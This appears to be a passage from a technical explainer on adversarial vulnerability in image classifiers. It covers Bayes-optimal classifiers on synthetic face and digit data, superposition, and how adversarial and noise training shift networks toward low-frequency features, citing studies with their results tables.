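The Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate rule for assigning images to classes. If two classes are equally common and have densities p₁ and p₂, it assigns an image x to class 1 when p₁(x) > p₂(x) and to class 2 otherwise. Richardson and Weiss wanted densities that produce recognisable faces and digits but are simple enough to evaluate.

They chose mixtures of factor analysers. A factor analyser generates an image as

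x = μ + Az + η,

where μ is a mean image, z is a short list of random numbers, the columns of A are the patterns those numbers control, and η is pixel noise. If the noise is faint, the images lie close to a flat, low-dimensional surface through μ. A mixture combines many such surfaces to approximate a curved one. The researchers built each dataset in four steps:

1. They divided the face photographs in the CelebA dataset by an attribute, such as smiling or not smiling, or took two digits from MNIST.
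2. They fitted a separate mixture to each class, with ten patterns per component for faces and six for digits.
3. They drew new training and test images from the two mixtures.
4. They classified each new image by comparing its density under the two mixtures, which is optimal because the images really do come from them.

This produced twelve face datasets and three digit datasets. The images are somewhat blurred but realistic. On real photographs, networks trained on the artificial faces were about five percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real faces.

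### The part played by the smallest variances

The optimal classifier is robust if the noise variance σ² is the same in every component of both classes, the components spread equally widely along their main patterns, and the surfaces of the two classes lie far apart. As σ shrinks towards zero, the optimal rule reduces to choosing the class with the nearest surface. An image lies almost on a surface of its own class and at least a distance d from any surface of the other class. A perturbation changes each of these distances by at most the perturbation's length, so for almost every image that length must be at least d/2 to change the decision, regardless of the number of pixels.

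The optimal classifier is vulnerable if the smallest variances of the two classes are very different. If the smallest variance of class 1 approaches zero while class 2 still varies in every direction, almost every image in class 1 ends up arbitrarily close to the decision boundary.

For example, suppose both classes have a mean of zero along v, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class 1 and 0.5 in class 2. Class 2 becomes more probable at a distance of 0.028 from the mean. A step of that size can reclassify nearly any image from class 1, although the optimal classifier is 97.5% accurate. Most images in class 2 are much further from the boundary. For both classes to be vulnerable, the narrow components of each class need a broad counterpart in the other.

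The first of these results is consistent with the Gaussian model, in which the classes share a covariance and the optimal classifier can still be vulnerable. Equal variances guarantee robustness only up to d/2, and d can be tiny. In the worked example, the class means are only 0.2 apart along H, whereas in the artificial dataset of male and female faces, the average distance from an image to the nearest surface of the other class is 6.2.

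The robust optimal classifier also relies on low-variance directions, as expected from inverse-variance weighting. The shortest line from an image to the decision surface runs along directions in which the image's component contains only noise. The classifier is robust because the classes are far apart along those directions.

As in the Gaussian model, whether the changed decisions count as adversarial depends on the definition. Richardson and Weiss count any perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* also requires the true label to stay the same. It shows that, under this definition, a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data distribution covers the whole input domain, as a Gaussian distribution does.

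### Attacking the optimal classifier

Richardson and Weiss made two versions of their datasets. In the symmetric version, every component had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the asymmetric version, each class also had an outlier component, centred near the average image, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every pixel. The attack followed the gradient until the decision changed, with no limit on size. On faces, perturbations shorter than 1.5 were almost invisible, while those with a length of about 3 were clearly noticeable. The average lengths needed to fool the optimal classifier were:

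| Classes | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Male, female | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Smiling, not smiling | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The lengths in the symmetric version are close to the predicted d/2, so the fifth prediction holds for only some distributions. We can learn little about photographs from the asymmetric version, because its vulnerability comes from an artificial component that consists of an average image obscured by strong noise.

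### Training on data with a robust optimum

Richardson and Weiss then trained a convolutional network and two support vector machines (SVMs) on the symmetric datasets. One SVM was linear. The other had a radial basis function (RBF) kernel and could learn a curved boundary, because it scores a new image by its distance from stored training images. These are the average lengths of successful perturbations:

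| Classes | Optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, not smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses, none | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup, none | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network was at least 98% accurate on all 15 datasets, but it was always easier to fool than the optimal classifier. Making it wider or deeper did not help, nor did training it on up to a million images. Richardson and Weiss conclude that the training method is at fault, since the RBF SVM learned a robust classifier from the same images.

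Although the SVM succeeded, it was less accurate than the network on the face datasets, averaging 95% compared with nearly 100%. Its true margins may also be smaller than the table suggests. An attack without a size limit should always succeed eventually, but this one failed on about a fifth of the SVM's images in some datasets, evidently because it sometimes got stuck.

A simpler dataset gives stronger evidence that the adversarial vulnerability comes from the network. Each class consisted of a single face with random noise added, equally strong in every direction. There are therefore no low-variance directions within the classes, and the optimal classifier is linear and robust. A convolutional network trained on these images was still vulnerable.

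### Why an accurate network can miss the robust solution

Data can contain fragile clues even when the optimal classifier is robust. Suppose two class means are 6.2 apart, with the difference spread evenly over 10,000 directions, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that used only one of these directions would be 99.9% accurate, but its boundary would be 0.031 from each mean. A classifier that used a hundred directions would make almost no errors, and its boundary would be 0.31 from each mean. Only a classifier that used all 10,000 would have the full margin of 3.1.

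Once a network has learned enough of these directions to fit the training images, learning the rest would reduce the loss very little. The architectural preferences described earlier could then determine which directions the network uses. This would explain how a network can rely on real differences between the classes and still be vulnerable when the optimal classifier is not. Richardson and Weiss did not measure which directions their networks used, so this explanation remains untested.

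Prach and Lampert (2024) proved in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that a shortage of data can have a similar effect. In their construction, all but one of the coordinates are +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate repeats the label on a tiny scale, as +δ or −δ. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is perfectly accurate and easy to learn, but a small perturbation can change its output. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier also exists, but learning it requires examples of most combinations of the other coordinates. With 50,000 training examples, 23 coordinates are enough to keep any learning method's average accuracy under attack below 51%.

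A shortage of data cannot explain the results on the symmetric datasets, because the SVM did well with the same images and a million images did not help the network. The amount of data may matter more for photographs. Prach and Lampert found that larger training sets reliably improved robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Real images and the unknown distribution

Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real CelebA photographs, using five attributes, and on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Small perturbations again fooled the convolutional networks and linear SVMs, while the RBF SVMs required much larger ones. But the RBF SVMs were on average about 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks on the faces and 7% less accurate on CIFAR-10.

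The SVM may have lost accuracy because it ignored fragile but useful detail, or because it compares raw pixels and the researchers did little to tune it. The best possible accuracy on real images is unknown, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real data may contain the unequal variances that make an optimal classifier vulnerable.

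Defenders of the data explanation can reply that the symmetric face datasets don't reproduce the fine detail of natural images. In a natural image, the variance keeps falling as the detail gets finer, and the classes may differ slightly but reliably in that detail. In the symmetric datasets, each component has ten main patterns, and the noise has the same variance in every other direction. The artificial classes are also easier to separate, with networks reaching 100% accuracy on the artificial heavy-makeup dataset but only 86% on the photographs.

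Prach and Lampert partly support this reply. They projected CIFAR-10 images onto sets of directions that contain only a tiny share of the variance, and standard networks could still classify the images accurately. Photographs therefore contain useful clues too small for a robust classifier to use, though larger features might contain the same information. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the fifth prediction untestable on photographs as long as their distribution is unknown.

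### Superposition as a cause inside the network

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition, in which a network stores more features than its internal activations have dimensions, contributes to adversarial vulnerability and may be its main cause. In their account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

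Reading the value of one feature also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so this interference is usually small, and the network can suppress it by ignoring weak signals. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, with signs chosen so that their interference adds up. For example, if 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of each direction with the whole set add up to 5. Without suppression, the worst perturbation then moves the reading of a feature √5, or about 2.2, times as far as it would if the directions were perpendicular.

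Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and reconstructed them. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, and the correlation was about 0.99 for one type of attack. The trend had one dip, where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

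The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust their superposition and measure the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as combinations of a few learned features. Among ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the approximation was more accurate for more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

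In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by controlling the width of a network's last hidden layer. On an artificial task, when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the layer had fewer dimensions, attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

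They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. With two dimensions before the output, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transformers' robustness stayed low at every width. Reducing the overlap in the last layer was not enough to protect them, though features may still have overlapped in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

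In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues found evidence against a simple link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread among them. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard or the network small, but increased it when the task was simple and the network large, so robustness could improve while superposition grew. Both this estimate and Gorton and Lewis's depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's real features. Shi and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that its importance in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

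The superposition explanation also depends heavily on the data, which determine what the features are, how rare they are and which ones occur together. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, independently trained networks arranged their features more similarly when the inputs were more strongly correlated, and the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Superposition does not predict which spatial frequencies a network will be sensitive to unless its features are already known. If those features moved with the data when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues exchanged low and high frequencies, the weak points would have moved too, so that experiment cannot distinguish superposition from inverse-variance weighting. The dataset of two noisy faces is harder for both explanations to account for, because it has no low-variance directions within the classes and a single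 feature is enough to tell the faces apart.

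## What adversarial training changes across the spectrum

The sixth prediction is that training against small perturbations makes a network rely more on high-variance directions and less on low-variance ones. For photographs, this means relying less on fine detail and more on broad shapes. In the linear model, we can calculate the size of this shift for both random noise and adversarial perturbations.

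### Adding noise to two Gaussian classes

Suppose every training input receives independent Gaussian noise of variance s² in every direction. The class means stay where they are, but the covariance grows from Σ to Σ + s²I. The best linear classifier for the noisy data then has the weights

w = (Σ + s²I)⁻¹μ.

The noise hardly affects a direction along which the data already vary much more than s². Where the data vary much less, the rule now divides the class difference by roughly s² instead of a tiny variance, so the weight collapses. In the worked example with directions L and H, the effect on unmodified inputs is as follows:

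| Noise s | Weight on H, relative to L | Accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 91% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 86% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 7.1 |

At s = 1 the two weights are equal, because 10/101 = 0.1/1.01. H now contributes only 1% of the classifier's average score, so the classifier is about as accurate as one that uses L alone. It has lost 8 percentage points of accuracy, but its boundary is 36 times as far away.

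### Training against an adversary

Ilyas and colleagues solved the same problem for an adversary in place of random noise. In their solution, the covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ falls as the attack gets stronger. Along a direction with almost no variance, the formula gives 1/λ. Along one with a large variance σ², it gives about σ² + 2/λ. Adversarial training therefore acts much like noise whose variance lies between 1/λ and 2/λ, depending on the direction. With 1/λ = 1, the weight on H is 0.92 times the weight on L.

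They also proved that this training can bring the gradient of the score closer to the line between the class means. In the worked example, the angle between them falls from 89° to 44° when the weights become equal. This change may be why the gradients of adversarially trained networks often look like recognisable parts of objects. Yin and colleagues suggested a similar reason, that these gradients contain mostly low frequencies.

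An adversary needs far less room than random noise to produce the same change. Kumano's formula for the most accurate classifier under attack has a constant τ in place of s². Maximising accuracy against perturbations of length ε gives

τ = εv / (m − ε),

where m is the distance from a class mean to the boundary and v is the variance of the data along the weight vector. (This is an original, unpublished derivation.) To make the weights on L and H equal, ε has to be only 0.14, whereas noise with s = 1 moves a typical input by about 1.4. Most of the noise runs parallel to the boundary or moves inputs away from it, while the adversary always pushes towards it.

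### Noise, blur and fog

Yin and colleagues trained three networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with standard training, one with Gaussian noise added to the images, and one with adversarial training. The noise had a standard deviation chosen at random between 0 and 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. In Fourier heat maps, which plot error under noise at each frequency, both Gaussian and adversarial training made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest.

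A test with noise of length 8, restricted to a band of frequencies, confirmed this. When the band covered only the lowest 3 by 3 frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two. In high-frequency bands, it did far worse than they did.

The perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained network had a spectrum resembling that of natural images and were no longer spread evenly across frequencies. The linear model can reproduce this. If b = 2, which gives a standard classifier equal weights at all frequencies, and τ equals the variance at frequency 4, the weight at frequency 16 is a sixteenth of the weight at frequency 1. The amplitude of photographs falls by the same factor between those frequencies.

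For noise training, however, the linear model predicts a smaller change than the heat maps show. If power falls as 1/f² and the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.2, a wave of frequency 16 has a variance of about 0.008, while the added noise has an average variance of 0.0033. The optimal weight would then fall by about 30% at frequency 16 and 10% at frequency 8. The actual change may be larger because fine detail is unevenly distributed. Most smooth parts of a photograph contain much less of it than average, so weak noise can hide it there.

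Yin and colleagues then tested the three networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with common kinds of damage. These accuracies are averages over five levels of severity:

| Test images | Standard training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
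| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Changed brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |

Both altered networks handle noise and blur, which mostly change fine detail, better than the standard network does, but they do worse on fog, which mostly changes broad areas of light and dark. On ImageNet, noise training likewise raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered it on foggy images from 57.2% to 47.4%.

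The worked example shows how such a trade-off can arise. Suppose a disturbance shifts every input 10 units towards the other class along L, the direction for broad shapes. The original classifier can still use H, the fine detail that made it easy to fool, and keeps an accuracy of 76%. The classifier trained with noise at s = 1 relies almost entirely on L, so its accuracy drops to 50%.

Reduced contrast and changed brightness, the other two kinds of low-frequency damage, fit less well. Much of the adversarially trained network's deficit on them comes from its lower accuracy on unmodified images. Relative to each network's accuracy on those images, reduced contrast lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the standard network's by 14. Changed brightness lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by almost nothing. Reduced contrast is also a poor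 test of the linear model, because shrinking every difference from the average image by the same factor would leave a linear classifier's decisions unchanged if its boundary passes through that average.

The network that received only the lowest 15 by 15 frequencies of each image gives cleaner evidence, because it was trained without noise or adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 8 percentage points lower than the standard network's in fog but only 4 points lower on unmodified images, so losing fine detail is enough to make fog more harmful.

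### Noise with the spectrum of fog

Training on low-frequency noise does not necessarily protect a network against fog, so frequency is not all that matters. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each Fourier wave on average, generated random noise with matching strength at each wave, and added it to a network's training images. The network's heat map showed better robustness to low-frequency noise, as expected, but its average accuracy in fog fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

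One suggestion is that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse detail, because photographs contain much more coarse detail. This fits the loss of accuracy when low frequencies are missing. A simpler difficulty is that a spectrum records only the strength of each wave, not how the waves line up or how the damage depends on the image, so noise with the same spectrum as fog can look nothing like it.

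Maiya and colleagues objected that low-frequency training does work. On every dataset they tried, networks trained against adversarial perturbations restricted to low frequencies resisted attacks at those frequencies. The two results are compatible, since the fog-noise network also became more robust to low-frequency noise but failed on fog, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

A network can improve on one kind of corruption without getting worse on another. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing those that change brightness or contrast. It scored 96.9% on unmodified images, 94.6% in fog and 78.3% under shot noise, beating the standard network on all three. Fog and shot noise are corruptions, not adversarial attacks, so the result does not show that a network can become adversarially robust without giving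 up fine detail.

### Low-frequency perturbations and high-frequency margins

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training enlarged the margins of networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of all at high frequencies. This seems paradoxical because the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network had almost no high-frequency content at any stage of training. On ImageNet, the standard network's margins at high frequencies were already much larger than the training perturbations, yet these margins still grew most.

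Their explanation is that training is very sensitive to the exact positions of the training points, so moving the points in one direction can change the decision boundary in a perpendicular direction. They compare this to a result on their synthetic dataset, which had one small feature and one large one. Slightly changing the small feature made networks stop using the large one. On this account, adversarial training hides some useful features from the network.

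The linear model produces the same pattern without any such sensitivity. The table uses the worked example and the formula for τ above:

| Adversary's limit ε | Share of the perturbation's squared length along L | Margin within L | Margin within H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.14 | 50% | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.91 | 99% | 10.0 | 91 |

The first row shows the direction of an attack on the classifier after standard training. After training against the strongest adversary, nearly all of the perturbation lies along L, and the margin within H is more than 400 times larger. The adversary rarely moves along H because the classifier has little weight there. Training keeps that weight small because the adversary would exploit a larger one.

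This can hold from the start of training. One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to the class difference, which is a hundred times larger along L than along H, so the first perturbations are also almost entirely along L. Wang and colleagues found that deep networks, too, learn coarse detail first, so an adversarially trained network may never learn much of the fine detail it later seems to ignore.

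The linear model predicts that the margin within L falls, but the measured margins grew at low frequencies too. The heat maps show a loss of robustness at the very lowest frequencies, but averaging over a block of 8 by 8 waves may hide it. The growth in margins across the spectrum suggests that standard networks have smaller margins than their data require, as Richardson and Weiss found on artificial faces.

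In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels, and trained the network a little further. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved much further from those 100 images along the original perturbations, but changed far less around 1,000 unaltered images. A linear classifier cannot make such local changes, because it applies the same weights to every input.

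### Adversarial training on exchanged frequencies

If adversarial training suppresses low-variance directions because of the data, swapping the images' low and high frequencies should reverse its effect. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the training on swapped images, adjusting the adversary's limits so that it could make the same changes as before. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations stayed in the high frequencies throughout training, and the margins visibly reversed, which they had not done after standard training. The data therefore help determine the weak directions on CIFAR-10 too.

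The networks did not cope equally well with the two versions, however. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training:

| Network | Ordinary images, no attack | Ordinary images, under attack | Exchanged images, no attack | Exchanged images, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 73.8% | 50.2% | 71.4% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 37.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.9% | 54.9% | 78.3% | 42.3% |

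After adversarial training, the exchange lowers accuracy under attack by 13 to 15 percentage points, whereas after standard training it lowered these networks' accuracy by about 2 points or less. The Gaussian model predicts no difference, since the exchange only relabels the axes. The researchers did not tune the training for exchanged images, which may account for part of the loss. Architecture may also matter more for robust training, because an adversarially trained network has to use the large features even where its design makes them hard to learn, while a standard network can rely on fragile features that it learns easily. On MNIST, the exchange made little difference to accuracy under attack.

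### Whether there is a shift on ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues dispute the general claim that adversarial training makes networks rely on low frequencies instead of high ones. In their single-frequency attacks, adversarial training moved the weak point from high to low frequencies only on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the weak point was not at high frequencies even before adversarial training, which improved robustness across the spectrum without changing the overall pattern.

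This corrects an overgeneralisation from CIFAR-10, but it does not refute the sixth prediction, which concerns the direction of the change rather than its starting point. The same paper reports that gradients on the two larger datasets became even more concentrated at lower frequencies after adversarial training. If the class difference on ImageNet fades quickly with frequency, as the margins of standard networks suggest, adversarial training has less reliance on fine detail to remove.

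They also varied how the training perturbation was split between the lower and upper halves of the frequency range. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, a larger low-frequency share made networks more robust but less accurate on unmodified images, although on ImageNet robustness fell steeply once the share reached 90%. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed as the low-frequency share grew, because training put too little perturbation into the high frequencies, where networks trained on that dataset are vulnerable. Adversarial training therefore needs to cover the frequencies a network would otherwise rely on, which differ between datasets.

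Training against low-frequency perturbations helps most on ImageNet. This can still fit the low-variance explanation, because the lower half of the 64 frequencies probably includes fairly fine stripes, many of which have very little variance.

### Relying on coarse detail is not enough

Robust networks do keep most of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the fine detail is missing. Huang and colleagues tested three ResNet-18s on images that contained only a central square of low frequencies. The last column gives accuracy on full images under a 20-step attack:

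| Training | Lowest 8 by 8 | Lowest 16 by 16 | All 32 by 32 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.9% | 46.7% | 94.4% | 0% |
| Standard, on the lowest 16 by 16 only | 45.3% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 57.8% | 78.6% | 82.0% | 51.7% |

The adversarially trained network loses only about 3 percentage points without the upper three quarters of the waves. It also does better on the coarsest images than the network trained only on low frequencies. Yet only the adversarially trained network withstands the attack. Adversarial training must therefore change how a network uses the coarse detail, as well as stop it from using the rest. The linear model is consistent with this, because τ also reduces the weights on the less variable waves within the low-frequency square.

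On Tiny ImageNet, the network still relies on fine detail after adversarial training. Keeping only the lowest 32 by 32 of the 64 by 64 frequencies cut the robust network's accuracy from 46.6% to 32.2%. Training against a moderate attack need not remove all of this reliance, and the linear formula also leaves some weight on fine detail.

Changes inside the network are consistent with this. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 had smoother first-layer filters after adversarial training than after standard training. The ratio of the first layer's average output to its variation around that average rose from about 1 to 2.0 during standard training and to 6.4 during adversarial training.

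Chen and colleagues confirmed this shift in 2025 by swapping frequencies between clean and adversarial images. Low and middle frequencies did most of the damage to an adversarially trained ResNet-18, while middle and high frequencies did most of the damage to a standard one. The shift is not itself evidence of robustness, because networks that are weak at similar frequencies can differ greatly in how large a perturbation it takes to fool them. Standard vision transformers were weak in a similar range to the adversarially trained ResNet-18, yet attacks reduced their accuracy to zero.

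Adversarial images made for the robust network had less high-frequency content in their spectra than those made for the standard network, but still more than the original photographs.

### Robust networks trained in other ways

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, asked whether the same shift occurs when robustness comes from another source. They trained one network so that its responses to pairs of images were similar or different where those of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex were. They trained another to classify images and predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex at the same time. Both networks used greyscale images, the first from CIFAR-10 and the second from TinyImageNet.

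For each network they found the smallest perturbation that led to a chosen wrong class, and the frequency below which half of that perturbation's power lay. Frequencies are in cycles per pixel, so the finest stripes along a row have a frequency of 0.5:

| Network | Average smallest perturbation, per pixel | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 1.34/255 | 0.442 |
| ResNet-18, mouse data | 3.09/255 | 0.316 |
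| VGG-19, standard | 1.93/255 | 0.316 |
| VGG-19, monkey data | 2.64/255 | 0.306 |

Evenly spread noise would have a half-power frequency of 0.40. The mouse data lowered the ResNet-18's half-power frequency from above that value to well below it. The standard VGG-19's was already below 0.40, which fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that TinyImageNet networks start out vulnerable at lower frequencies. The monkey data made the VGG-19 37% harder to fool but hardly changed its half-power frequency, so at least some of the gain must have a cause other than a shift in frequency.

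Li and colleagues also combined the coarse part of one photograph with the fine part of another, and found the dividing frequency at which a network was equally likely to classify the hybrid as either photograph's class. Using the mouse data lowered this frequency from 0.53 to 0.37 of the highest frequency along a row, and using the monkey data lowered it from 0.43 to 0.38, so both networks relied more on the coarse part than before. This test is informative because it measures which of two intact sources of information a network relies on, without depending on an attack.

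Their colour CIFAR-10 networks included seven built to resist attacks and two built to resist corruptions. All nine had lower half-power frequencies than the standard networks, and networks with lower half-power frequencies tended to require larger perturbations to fool them. Their explanation is close to the low-variance one.

They tested this by placing a fixed filter in front of a ResNet-18. The filter either blurred the images or kept only their highest-variance principal components. They report that blurring defends against both attacks and corruptions. This is consistent with the near-total failure of Huang and colleagues' low-frequency network, because the two studies measured robustness differently. A filter can double or triple the smallest perturbation that fools a network, from about 1/255, and the network will still fail against an attack of 8/255.

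The artificial neurons in robust networks also prefer frequencies more like those preferred by neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) found this by testing networks with striped patches of ten frequencies, ten orientations and ten phases. The variance of the robust networks' internal responses was also concentrated in slightly fewer principal components, which the study attributes to a smaller contribution from fine features.

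Diffusion models are a closer test of the noise calculation, because they learn to remove Gaussian noise from images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) kept such a model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its internal features. On CIFAR-10, perturbations against this classifier had less high-frequency content than those against a standard network, much like perturbations against an adversarially trained one. The paper suggests that the noisy training images are the likely reason, as the formula with Σ + s²I would predict. The classifier resisted small perturbations better than a standard network but still needed adversarial training to compete with robust networks.

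The paper then used the diffusion features in adversarial training, rewarding the classifier for representing each attacked image in a similar way. This improved accuracy on both unmodified and attacked images for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the Gaussian model, a classifier that is already the best possible against a given attack cannot improve both accuracies at once. Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training is therefore due to imperfect training rather than the loss of fragile clues.
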